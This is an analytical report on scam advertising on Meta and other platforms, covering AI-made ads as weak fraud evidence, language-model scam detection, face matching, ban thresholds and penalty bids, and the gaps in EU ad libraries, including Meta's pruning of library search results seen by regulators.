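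Advertisers also have a financial reason not to disclose their use of AI. In a study from New York University's Stern business school, disclosing AI reduced an ad's click-through rate, the share of viewers who click, by 31.5%. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, cites this figure in its August 2026 guidelines to argue against labelling every use of AI, according to PPC Land (2026). The loss would be worse for an advertiser who pays for clicks in an auction. Under Facebook's formula, ignoring the user-value term, an ad 31.5% less likely to be clicked needs a bid about 46% higher to compete as well as before.

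### Why "AI-made" is weak evidence of fraud

Suppose 1% of ads are scams, and 60% of scam ads and 9% of honest ads are AI-made. The 9% is close to Resemble AI's count, and the other two figures are made up for illustration.

Out of 10,000 ads, 100 are scams and 60 of those are AI-made. Of the 9,900 honest ads, 891 are AI-made. A perfect detector would flag 951 ads, and only 60 of them would be scams:

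60 / (60 + 891) ≈ 6.3%

So an AI-made ad has about a 6% chance of being a scam, over six times the 1% chance for an ad picked at random. AI use is therefore a warning sign, but a platform that blocked every AI-made ad would block about 15 honest ads for each scam it stopped and still let through 40 of the 100 scams.

This table shows how the chance that an AI-made ad is a scam changes with the other two figures, assuming 60% of scams are AI-made.

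| Share of honest ads that are AI-made | 1% of ads are scams | 10% of ads are scams |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17% | 69% |
| 9% | 6% | 43% |
| 30% | 2% | 18% |

The share of honest ads that use AI is likely to rise because platforms offer AI tools to advertisers, as Meta did when Horwitz bought test ads. As that share rises, AI use will become a weaker sign of fraud.

A better detector of AI-made content would hardly help reviewers find scams, because only about 6% of the ads flagged by a perfect detector would be scams. With Meta's detector, the share would be about 5%, given its 85.3% catch rate and a rate of about 2% for wrongly flagging real posts. The 2% is an estimate that assumes its test posts had the same mix as its training posts, of which 15% were AI-made. With GPT-5.4-mini's error rates on the 340 test images, the share would be about 3%.

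AI use is much stronger evidence of a scam when combined with other facts. If 30% of the ads in which a famous person recommends an investment were scams, and the other two percentages stayed the same, an AI-made ad of this type would have a 74% chance of being a scam. The real chance might be higher, since few honest firms would fake a celebrity's endorsement. AI can also be direct evidence of deception when the picture is supposed to prove something. For example, an AI-made "after" photo is no evidence that a miracle cure works. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) sees a much stronger case for disclosure when an advertiser uses AI visuals to show that a product removes more stains or whitens better.

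### Asking a model whether something is a scam

A platform could use a model to judge whether an ad is fraudulent, without checking whether AI made it. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on a similar task, using 2,742 messages rather than ads. The messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, from Google Images and from paid participants who sent in screenshots. The researchers labelled 1,295 as scams, 645 as honest and 802 as uncertain, and asked each model to choose among the same three labels.

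The best models chose the right label about 65% of the time. OpenAI's o1 caught 92% of the scams, but a third of the messages it called scams were honest or uncertain, and it recognised only 58% of honest messages. Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's small models, caught over 98% of the scams but recognised only 2% of honest messages, because it called almost everything a scam. An ad platform could not use a model like that because it would block nearly all the platform's customers.

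A smaller model that the researchers trained on their own examples labelled 59% of the test messages correctly, about as well as the larger models. On nearly 60,000 messages from a security company, its score fell to 39%, while Llama 3.1 70B, which had no special training, still got 60%. This matters for ad review because scammers keep changing their stories.

All nine models are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones would presumably do much better. But the researchers labelled 29% of the messages "uncertain" because even expert annotators could not classify them without more information, such as the sender's address or details of the link. A stronger model would have the same difficulty if it saw only the text. A platform can also check the landing page and the advertiser's record.

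Meta (2026) tested a system that looks at the offer in this way. In one case it recognised a fake shop from the combination of a genuine logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address, regardless of whether AI had made the logo or the pictures. In wider tests, Meta reported that the system reduced views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by a modest 7%.

### Labelling rules, and whether scammers would follow them

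New York's law on synthetic performers, in effect since 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose an AI-made performer who looks like a real human. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required makers of AI generators to mark their tools' output in a machine-readable form, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to say so. Rijo notes that both laws put most of the duty on the people who make or use the ad rather than on the platform that shows it.

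New York's law does not cover the best-known scam ads. It defines a synthetic performer as one who is not recognisable as any identifiable natural performer, so it covers an invented woman praising a face cream but not a deepfake of Elon Musk praising a trading platform. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The call centres in the Scam Empire files paid affiliates about $1,000 for each victim, so the fine would be a minor expense even if it could be collected.

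Scammers have no reason to comply with Article 50's duty to label deepfakes of real people, because the label would give away the trick. They are already committing fraud, so the further offence of not labelling it is unlikely to worry them, and the authorities would have to find them first. The duty on toolmakers to mark their output is more promising because it does not depend on the scammer's honesty. A video made with a mainstream tool will carry the mark unless the scammer removes it, and platforms can check for it. Scammers can avoid the mark by using a generator whose developer ignores the rule.

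Meta said in July 2026 that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which requires signatories to use specific labels for AI content, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI disclosure pact will reel in AI slop*. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* that China was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on all AI-made content in public online spaces. Just over two-thirds of the 40 popular social media platforms they examined in 2025 had explicit policies on AI content, and the others relied on their general rules.

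Labels could help reviewers catch scams indirectly if honest advertisers used them. If 90% of the honest ads among the 951 AI-made ads in the calculation above were labelled, that would leave about 89 unlabelled honest ads and 60 unlabelled scams, so an unlabelled AI-made ad would have about a 40% chance of being a scam. With the error rates estimated for Meta's detector, only about 17% of the unlabelled ads it flagged would be scams, because many of them would be real photos. But there were only two disclosures in 3,379 files, so a missing label currently doesn't help a reviewer identify scams.

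### Matching faces

Meta began testing face matching against celebrity-bait ads in October 2024. When its systems flag an ad as a possible scam that may show a public figure whom scammers are likely to use, software turns each face in the ad into an embedding and compares it with embeddings made from the public figure's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If they match, Meta still has to decide whether the ad is a scam, because celebrities also appear in many honest ads. It blocks the ad if it decides that it is a scam, and deletes the facial data from the ad either way.

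The method works equally well on a deepfake, a stolen photo or a crude cut-and-paste job, so using a generator that forensic detectors don't know doesn't help a scammer evade it. It cannot help with ads that show no face, such as those that use only a cloned voice or lead to a fake news story about a celebrity, as in the OCCRP investigation.

A bigger weakness is that Meta runs face matching only on ads that its systems already suspect, so it never checks a celebrity-bait ad that they don't flag. The person shown also has to be enrolled. In most places Meta enrols public figures and lets them opt out, but in the EU and the UK they have to opt in. A scammer targeting Germans could therefore use a local doctor or financial journalist who hasn't opted in. Meta said in February 2026 that the programme covered more than 500,000 people (Meta, 2026).

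A longer list also increases the risk of false matches. Suppose the software had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching a stranger's face to any one person on the list. If it compared that face with all 500,000 people, the chance of at least one false match would be about 39%. Checking only suspicious ads, or only the celebrity the ad seems to show, keeps this risk much lower. A false match would not by itself block an honest ad, as long as the later scam check worked properly.

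Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024, since updated) reports that, in testing, expanding face matching more than doubled the number of celebrity-bait scam ads Meta could detect and remove. This suggests that Meta's older systems had been missing many of these ads or had lacked the evidence to act on them. Meta gives no total, so the number of ads it still missed could be small or very large.

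Its other result is that user reports of celebrity-bait ads, relative to total ad impressions, fell by 22% worldwide in the first half of 2025. Face matching was only one of several measures Meta had introduced over the previous year, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to it. Reports would also fall if users gave up reporting or if the fakes became more convincing. Even if reports track scams closely, most of the problem remains after a 22% fall.

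Meta (2026) says newer AI systems helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. But that result concerns fake accounts, not ads, and Meta does not attribute it to face matching.

Celebrity bait has not disappeared. One of the advertisers Meta sued in February 2026 had impersonated well-known figures in Brazil, including the oncologist Drauzio Varella, who called the company's legal action "a drop in the ocean", according to Arab News. Da Costa's *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams* (November 2026) described fake diabetes ads on Facebook that used the American billionaire. Someone as famous as Cuban should be among the easiest people to protect. The ads may have got through because Meta's systems never flagged them as suspicious, and if so, a longer list of faces would not have stopped them.

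## How a fraud score becomes a ban, a higher price or no action

A fraud model estimates the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, such as 90%. The platform then needs a policy for when to ban the advertiser, charge it more for ads or leave it alone. Two platforms with the same model could let through very different numbers of scams, depending on how they weigh banning a legitimate advertiser against missing a scammer.

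### Where to set the threshold

Let *C1* be the cost of banning an honest advertiser and *C2* the cost of letting a scammer run. If the probability of fraud is *p*, a ban costs (1 − *p*) × *C1* on average, because it does harm only if the advertiser is honest. Doing nothing costs *p* × *C2* on average. A ban is the cheaper choice if

*p* × *C2* > (1 − *p*) × *C1*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*)

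If banning an honest advertiser is as bad as letting a scammer run ads, the platform should ban anyone who is more likely than not to be a scammer. If letting a scammer run ads is nine times as bad, it should ban anyone with a score over 10%, even though most advertisers with a score of 11% are honest.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule and applies it to a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. In the example, refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount because the bank is liable. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%.

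Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers comes from internal documents, written between 2021 and 2025, that Reuters described in a series of stories. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories in full. Setting *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*) equal to 0.95 gives

*C1* = 19 × *C2*

so the threshold makes sense only if a wrongful ban is 19 times as costly as a missed scammer. Take 100 advertisers who each have a 90% chance of being scammers. About 90 of them are scammers and 10 are honest, and under Meta's rule all 100 keep their accounts.

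Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Reuters does not report that Meta denied the 95% figure, though Meta may have changed it since.

### Whether a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad

There are decent arguments for a high threshold. A small firm that finds its customers through Facebook could lose most of its income overnight if banned, and some of the firms that platforms flag are honest ones that hired a consultant who once ran scam ads. A ban also does less good if the scammer can open a new account the next day, which shrinks *C2*, the difference between banning a scammer and not banning one.

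The model's probabilities may be wrong too. Elkan notes that some common kinds of classifier give scores too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding the right cutoff by testing. If only 80% of the advertisers that Meta's model scored at 95% were scammers, the threshold would imply a ratio of 4 instead of 19.

The main argument against the weighting is that victims lose so much. The call centres in the Scam Empire files took an average of about $8,300 from each victim. If a scam advertiser finds just one victim before Meta stops it, a wrongful ban would have to cost an honest advertiser about $158,000 to be 19 times as bad as that victim's loss. Some honest advertisers would lose that much from a ban, but most small ones probably wouldn't, particularly if they could appeal.

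Unlike Elkan's bank, Meta mostly doesn't pay for the fraud, so its *C2* can be far smaller than society's. A 2022 document classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem that made for a bad "user experience". The Wall Street Journal also reported that Meta had put avoiding mistaken takedowns ahead of safety, according to County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a lawsuit against Meta that relies largely on press reports.

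Meta does bear some of the cost. It argues in *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) that scams undermine trust in its advertising system. Rob Leathern, Meta's former head of business integrity operations, makes the same point in Lazarus (2025), *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*. But Meta receives the revenue from a scam ad immediately, while trust erodes slowly. Regulators can raise *C2* more directly. An internal Meta analysis estimated that possible European and British rules making the company liable for scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. The EU could also fine Meta up to 6% of turnover, according to Markovic (2026), *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*.

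### Charging suspects more

Meta's systems estimate the probability of fraud before each ad auction. In 2024 the company introduced penalty bids for advertisers who looked like scammers but fell short of the 95% threshold for a ban.

The county's complaint has a simplified example of the auction. An ad with a $2 bid and a quality value of $2 scores $4, and beats an ad with a $3 bid and a quality value of $0.50, which scores $3.50. If Meta took a $1 penalty off the first ad's score, the advertiser would need to bid more than $2.50 to win. It could bid that much and pay Meta more, or drop out and let the other ad run. The Reuters stories don't give the size of the real penalties.

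Price penalties probably work best against scams with thin margins, such as shops selling cheap counterfeits. The Scam Empire affiliates earned about $70 for each form a victim filled in, so many of them could have absorbed higher ad prices. Meta's ad personalisation also works against the penalties because, according to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them.

A platform may not need an option between a ban and no action. Suppose a price penalty halves the number of times a suspect's ads appear. If it also does half the damage of a ban to an honest advertiser and prevents half the harm from a scammer, its expected harm is exactly midway between that of a ban and that of no action, so one of those two is always at least as good. The penalty can be the best choice only if it does less than half the damage to honest advertisers or prevents more than half the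 harm from scammers. The first is plausible, because a shop can survive a month of expensive ads more easily than the loss of its account.

A penalty also brings in money, which a ban doesn't. The documents say Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each, which would offset part of the lost revenue. A consumer lawsuit described in KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* goes further, alleging that "the riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes". Stone said the penalty's aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that testing in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

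If Stone is right, penalty bids cost Meta money compared with doing nothing, which counts against the lawsuit's claim. But a ban would presumably have cost it more. Stone did not say how much scam reports fell, so it's hard to tell how much users benefited.

County of Santa Clara argues that Meta could reject the ads, since it had already identified them as likely scams. That would be reasonable at a score of 90%. At 60%, it would shut out 40 honest advertisers for every 60 scammers, and the right choice again depends on *C1* and *C2*. The county also alleges that Meta can move the 95% threshold to hit revenue targets, but it does so "on information and belief" and quotes no document that shows it.

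Meta's treatment of Beijing Tengze Technology, then one of its 200 biggest advertisers, is difficult to defend. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules on deceptive practices, but it charged the company higher prices and kept it as a customer. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties but didn't say when. Reporters who looked for the company's listed address on a residential street in a mountain town found that it did not exist.

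### How many strikes an advertiser gets

Meta also gave advertisers a strike each time it flagged them for promoting financial fraud. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser needed at least eight strikes before Meta blocked it. Some bigger spenders, called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500, according to other documents. EMARKETER's *Instagram and Facebook face ‘epidemic of scams,’ becoming a base for fraud* cites a document seen by The Wall Street Journal that gives a range of eight to 32 strikes, or four to 16 if a Meta employee escalated the problem. Reuters reports Stone's general objection that the documents are selective, but no specific reply from Meta about strikes.

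A limit of eight strikes is probably lenient. Even if half of all strikes were mistakes, the chance of eight mistakes in a row would be 1 in 256, provided the mistakes were independent. Often they aren't. A genuine investment adviser whose ads resemble scam ads could get a strike every time for the same reason.

A higher strike limit for large advertisers also makes some sense, because they run more ads. In Tencent's live trial, ARGUS wrongly flagged 0.32% of ads. At that rate, an honest advertiser with 150,000 ads would collect about 480 false flags. But a platform could allow for this by measuring strikes as a share of the advertiser's ads, a test Beijing Tengze would have failed immediately.

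Four scam campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. That year a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still live more than six months later. Meta took them down after Reuters asked about them.

### The limit on lost revenue

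In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion, according to a February document. "Let's be cautious," wrote the manager in charge, who noted that the limit covered both scam ads and "benign" ones blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit.

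Even as a soft limit, it changes the calculation, because it treats the loss of a scammer's money as a cost. Let *R* be the revenue a platform gives up when it bans a scammer. The rule becomes

*p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2* − *R*)

As *R* grows, the threshold rises. If *R* is as large as *C2*, the platform should never ban anyone. Elkan treats that as a sign that the costs are unreasonable, since a correct decision should not cost more than a mistake.

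A platform that thought the two mistakes equally bad would set its threshold at 50%, but counting revenue worth 95% of *C2* as a loss would raise the threshold to about 95%. The documents do not show how Meta chose its figure, so the ratio of 19 could reflect concern for honest advertisers, concern for revenue or both. Meta does say in its financial disclosures that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue".

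The limit was small compared with Meta's own estimate of its revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, which was about $7 billion a year, or $3.5 billion per half-year. If the vetting team had spent its whole allowance on those ads and never made a mistake, it could have removed about 4% of that revenue. Other teams and automatic systems were also blocking ads, so Meta as a whole could have removed more.

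Meta also set targets for the share of its revenue that came from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. It put the 2024 share at 10.1% and aimed to bring that down to 7.3% by the close of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. County of Santa Clara points out that Meta could hit such a target just by growing its revenue. Revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025, so a fall from 10.1% to 7.3% would have cut the share by 28% but the dollar amount by only about 12%.

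### Protected accounts and the China team

Chinese users can't normally use Facebook or Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which earn a commission of roughly 10% and pass some accounts on to smaller agencies. Meta gave the large agencies the "mistake prevention" described earlier, so a high fraud score had no effect on their ads until someone had time to review them.

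Meta had a legitimate reason for a second review. Shein and Temu, two Chinese retailers, were its largest advertisers worldwide, and according to the documents they were not the source of the fraud. Removing their ads by mistake would have been expensive. But the second review also protected customers whom Meta could not identify because they advertised through the smaller agencies.

Elkan shows why such a group calls for less leniency. Suppose a model learned from advertisers of whom 10% were scammers, and it gives a new advertiser a score of 70%. If half of the new advertiser's group are scammers, and scammers and honest firms otherwise look the same as before, the true probability that it is a scammer is about 95%. Evidence that would justify only a penalty bid elsewhere would therefore justify a ban in this group. Meta found a group like this in late 2024, when half of the advertising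 from its newly verified Chinese agencies, worth $240 million a year, broke its rules.

Meta calculated that about 19% of its 2024 revenue from China, or more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a team to deal with this, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to a late-2024 document, the team was "asked to pause" following an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

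Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Lazarus also quotes Stone as saying that the teams had doubled their target for reducing scams, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months. Both accounts could be true, since reports could have fallen worldwide while banned ads from China recovered.

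The episode is some of the best evidence that Meta could have caught far more with the tools it had. No new detection technology explains a drop from 19% to 9% within months, followed by a rise when the team left. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, and scammers may also have adapted to the team's methods. Reaching 9% was also expensive. Ten percentage points of Meta's China revenue came to about $1.8 billion a year, or $900 million per half-year. If honest advertisers had not replaced that money, the same campaign in early 2025 would have cost nearly seven times the 0.15% limit.

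In February 2025 managers decided to stop aiming for Chinese advertisers to meet the same standard as advertisers elsewhere, and to "maintain the % of global harm" instead. Stone said this was part of focusing resources on the highest-risk harms worldwide.

In a sample from that spring, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in one month, and over 75% of the spending came from protected accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, and first checked that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said the numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

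Meta started paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads. Leathern, speaking to Lazarus, suggested the simpler step of measuring each agency's violation rate and dropping the worst agencies. That would penalize the firms that choose the customers and make it harder for a banned advertiser to return through the same agency.

### The Reuters test ads and Meta's AI variants

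In November 2025, Horwitz ran test ads in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil that promised returns of 10% a week. The ads reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told everyone who replied that he was a reporter and that such returns were too good to be true.

Meta responded by deleting its public directory of advertising partners and reviewing the programme. Stone said its rules already barred its Chinese partners from working with agencies outside China. In February 2026 Meta also sent cease-and-desist letters to eight marketing consultants who had advertised ways to evade its enforcement. A single test with a few hundred dollars shows that an offer no honest investment could match ran for a week, but it can't show how often such ads get through.

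Meta's Advantage+ tool suggested variants that were more misleading than the ads Horwitz had written. It added AI-generated people and a question about whether viewers were tired of living paycheck to paycheck. Meta suggested that Horwitz approve all ten variants at once, after which its system would have tested them and moved the budget to whichever did best. For a scam ad, that means favoring the version that fools the most people. Horwitz declined, so nobody knows whether review would have stopped the variants.

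Meta's tool can also put false claims into honest ads. *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes reports that the tool offered customers discounts even when advertisers had turned promotions off. To customers, a discount that the shop won't honour looks like a scam. If review models are trained on complaints about such ads, they could give honest shops higher fraud scores.

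Since 30 October 2026, Meta's terms have made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI creates or changes in their ads, including through features that Meta switches on itself. This is according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026), which relies on Adweek's reading of the terms. In October 2026, the online bookseller Bookshop.org found an AI illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. It has since turned off all of Meta's AI ad features.

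## What ad libraries record and what they leave out

Almost everything the public knows about Meta's thresholds, strikes and penalty bids comes from leaks. Without a leak, an outsider who wants to check a platform's ad review has to search its ad library.

Meta opened its Ad Library in 2018, two years after Russian advertisers posing as American activists bought political ads on Facebook, some paying in roubles. The internal documents Horwitz obtained show Meta expected the library to earn it goodwill, particularly over political ads. The library held only political ads until 2019, when Meta extended it to others. Google and other competitors soon opened their own.

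No US federal law requires a library of ordinary commercial ads, so each platform decides what Americans can look up. Meta keeps US political ads for seven years and gives a rough figure for what each one cost, but it shows other American ads only while they are running. The Tech Transparency Project could total the spending of 63 advertisers of fake benefits because their ads counted as political. Ads for a fake trading platform that ran in the US last spring would probably be gone from the library. TikTok opened its library in 2023 for ads shown in Europe, but not for American ones.

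### What Article 39 requires

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to maintain an ad library. They must keep each ad in the library while it runs and for a year after it was last shown (Council of the EU, 2022). Users must be able to search by several criteria at once, and researchers must be able to collect the data automatically through a software interface (API).

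For each ad, the library must show the content, including the product or brand and the subject matter. It must name the person or company the ad ran for, and whoever paid if that was someone else. It must also give the dates the ad ran, the main criteria used to target or exclude groups of people, and the number of people reached, broken down by country where that applies.

Article 39 does not require the price paid, the number of impressions, the number of users who reported the ad or the platform's own fraud score, all of which a fraud investigator would want. Without impressions, a researcher can estimate prevalence as a share of ads or of reach, but not as a share of ad views. Article 39 does not mention the landing page either. Some libraries show the ad's link, but a scammer who uses cloaking can send anyone who follows it from the library to a harmless page.

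The duty applies only to platforms that the European Commission has designated. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 39 starts to apply four months after the Commission notifies a company, so their libraries are due around December. Smaller websites have no such duty, and it is uncertain whether the ad networks that supply their ads do. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) argue in *The EU Digital Services Act* that ad networks count as platforms and that some may be large enough to need a library.

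### How the Meta, Google and TikTok libraries compare

*Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian telecommunications research institute ÖIAT, is the best recent comparison. It rated the libraries of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat on 13 criteria drawn from Article 39, and checked whether ads seen in users' feeds appeared in the libraries. No library fully complied. Meta's came closest, and Snapchat's was the worst, with most of the ads from the feed missing. The table describes the Meta, Google and TikTok libraries as of April 2026.

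| | Meta | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | By keyword or advertiser, with filters for country, date, language, media type and whether the ad is still running | By advertiser name or web address only | By keyword or advertiser, but obvious keywords often return nothing relevant |
| Ad content | Image or video, text, link and dates | Image or video, text, link and dates | Video, without its description, hashtags or link |
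| Targeting | Age, gender and location | Only whether the advertiser used broad categories such as demographics or location | Age, gender, country and sometimes interests or past activity |
| Reach | Exact figure, broken down by location, gender and age | Broad range, one country at a time | Broad range |

All three offer an API, though Meta's returns ordinary commercial ads only if they ran in the EU or the UK.

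Researchers can search Meta's ad library for a phrase such as "guaranteed profit" to find scams. In Google's library they can look up an advertiser they already suspect, but they can't search for phrases. They therefore find many more scam ads on Meta than on Google, and would even if the two platforms carried equal numbers. Meta's keyword search could still miss a video that shows a celebrity's face without naming the person in the text. ÖIAT also found that searching for phrases copied from an ad did not reliably return it, and that some ads researchers had found earlier were later missing.

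TikTok and Google report reach in ranges such as "0–1K" and "1K–10K", which makes it hard to use. A hundred scam ads in the second range could have reached between 100,000 and a million people in total, even before allowing for people who saw more than one. Getting Google's figures for the whole EU would take 27 separate searches, one per country.

All the libraries have fields for the ad's buyer, but advertisers can type whatever they like in them. Google and Meta check official documents for some advertisers, but many can run ads without this check. A name in the library is therefore weak evidence of who is behind a scam.

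The libraries' targeting data is also unreliable. For *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to collect the ads that volunteers in Germany saw, along with the notices explaining why they were seeing each ad. They found that Google's library lacked 46.5% of the targeting details in its notices, and X's lacked 28.9%.

Benzaamia and colleagues also ran their own ads and found that the libraries listed every targeting choice as the advertiser's, including some made by the platform's software. This hides part of the platform's role in spreading scam ads. If a fake investment ad reached mostly pensioners, the library could not show whether the scammer chose them or the platform's software selected them because it predicted they were likelier to click.

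### No record of whether AI made the ad

Article 39 of the DSA does not require ad libraries to record whether an ad contains AI-made content. Article 35 lists deepfake labels only as one of several measures a large platform may take to reduce risks, and those labels would appear where users see the content. Nothing in the DSA requires them to appear in the ad library as well.

Resemble AI found that Meta's library has no field marking ads as AI-generated. ÖIAT does not mention one in the other libraries, but it was testing them against Article 39 and had no reason to look. Counting AI-made scam ads therefore requires downloading the files and either running a detector on them or judging them by eye, and both methods introduce errors into the count. A platform that already labels AI ads in its own menus could add the label to its library with little work, but the label would mostly cover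 ads from honest advertisers.

### What disappears when a platform removes an ad

Article 39(3) creates the most serious gap for anyone studying scam ads. When a platform removes an ad because it may be illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the library "shall not include" the ad's content, the person on whose behalf it ran or the person who paid. A platform therefore cannot leave the ad on view for researchers, even if it wants to. The library must instead give the reasons for the removal, including the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated tools, and which law or rule it applied.

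The prohibition has sensible reasons behind it. If a library kept a scam ad on view, the ad could keep sending people to the scam, and a deepfake would keep misrepresenting the person it shows. Because the platform may be wrong, naming the buyer could also falsely implicate an honest firm in fraud. But the prohibition also keeps outsiders from checking the platform's work. They can't tell whether a removed ad was a scam or an honest ad flagged by mistake, or whether this week's ad comes from the same advertiser whose ads the platform removed last week.

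When a library drops ads that the platform has removed, a count of its scam ads measures mainly what review has missed so far. Suppose one platform lets 1,000 scam ads start running and removes 900 of them within a day, while another lets through 200 and removes 100. A researcher who searches both libraries a day later would find 100 scam ads in each. From those counts, the researcher couldn't tell that the first platform let through five times as many scam ads, or that it removed 90% of them while the second removed half. Researchers can recover some of this information by downloading the library every day and keeping copies, as long as they collect an ad before the platform removes it.

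The library does keep a removed ad's dates, targeting and reach. In principle, an outsider could use them to work out how long removed ads ran and how many people saw them, which would be a useful measure of late enforcement. This would work only if the stated reason for removal were specific enough to separate scams from other violations, such as profanity.

Under Article 40, researchers can also apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data, which might include removed ads. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if granting it would expose trade secrets. Most journalists and watchdog groups would not qualify, though they have done much of the work on scam ads so far.

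### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Since 2023, platforms have had to send a statement of reasons to a public EU database each time they remove or restrict something. In theory, these statements could make up for some of what the ad libraries leave out.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined all 630 million records of decisions that eight large platforms submitted to a database in the second half of 2025. The records describe each decision but not the content, and an outsider cannot match one to a particular user or ad, even if the removed ad has an entry in an ad library. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that platforms often said only that content broke their terms, without identifying the rule.

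The law requires platforms to report "without undue delay", but some sent their records late. X submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its typical record arrived about 31 days after the decision. TikTok's typical delay was nearly 18 days, while YouTube's was one day.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the database with the platforms' own published reports, which should describe the same decisions. YouTube reported about 30 million actions enforcing its own rules on users' content, but the database contained 170,000. X reported 388,095 actions that followed notices of illegal content, while the database had none. Snapchat reported 2,961 such actions, and the database had about 1.8 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of automated moderation but marked none of their records in the database as fully automated.

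YouTube reports ads separately, and its ad figures match the database much more closely. Its report lists 48.3 million actions against ads that broke its rules, and the database has 49.0 million, or 94% of all the records YouTube sent. Most platforms don't report ads separately, so the study gives no comparable check on Meta's ad review.

YouTube also reported that its automated ad moderation had a recall of 99.96%, or about one miss per 2,500 violating ads. YouTube could only have measured this against violations it knew about, so the figure probably excludes ads that passed every check and that nobody reported. Outsiders still lack the true catch rate. The reported recall for users' content was 0.15%, and a gap that wide suggests that the two figures measure different things.

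Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, studied 1.58 billion records from around the 2024 European elections and found that faults from the database's first months were still there a year after its launch. Trujillo and colleagues found many of the same faults after the Commission introduced standard templates for the platforms' reports in July 2025.

### How Meta cleaned up its search results

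Meta's library is the easiest to search, and regulators have used it. In 2024 Japanese officials were angry about the many scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including AI-made celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser. According to documents that Horwitz described in December 2025, Meta's staff realised that the officials were searching the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well the company was dealing with scams.

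Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted any ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A Japanese legislator, Fumiaki Kobayashi, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

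Meta then added the method to what it called its "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, and used it in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff built long lists of keywords that regulators in each country might type. Managers also proposed eventually removing keyword search, but decided against it because they worried about how regulators would react. Meta says it is not considering the idea.

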